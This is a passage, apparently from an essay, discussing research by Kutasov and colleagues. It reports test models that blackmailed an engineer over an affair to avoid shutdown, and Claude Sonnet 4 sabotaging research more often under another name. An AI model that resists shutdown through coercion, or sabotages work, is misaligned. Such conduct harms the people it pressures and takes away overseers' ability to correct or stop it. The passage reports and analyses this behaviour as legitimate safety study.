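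Some of the blackmailing models wrote out reasoning that closely follows the thesis. In Kutasov and colleagues' example, a model instructed to serve American interests reasoned that a shutdown would stop it from doing so, and decided to use an engineer's affair as leverage. It did not mention wanting to survive for its own sake.

The model may still have been imitating a fictional AI that reasons this way. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name. Changing the name would not make sabotage more useful for achieving the goal, so instrumental reasoning alone cannot explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the model to behave well as the character Claude, and that under another name it relied on what it had learned about AIs from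 other people's writing.
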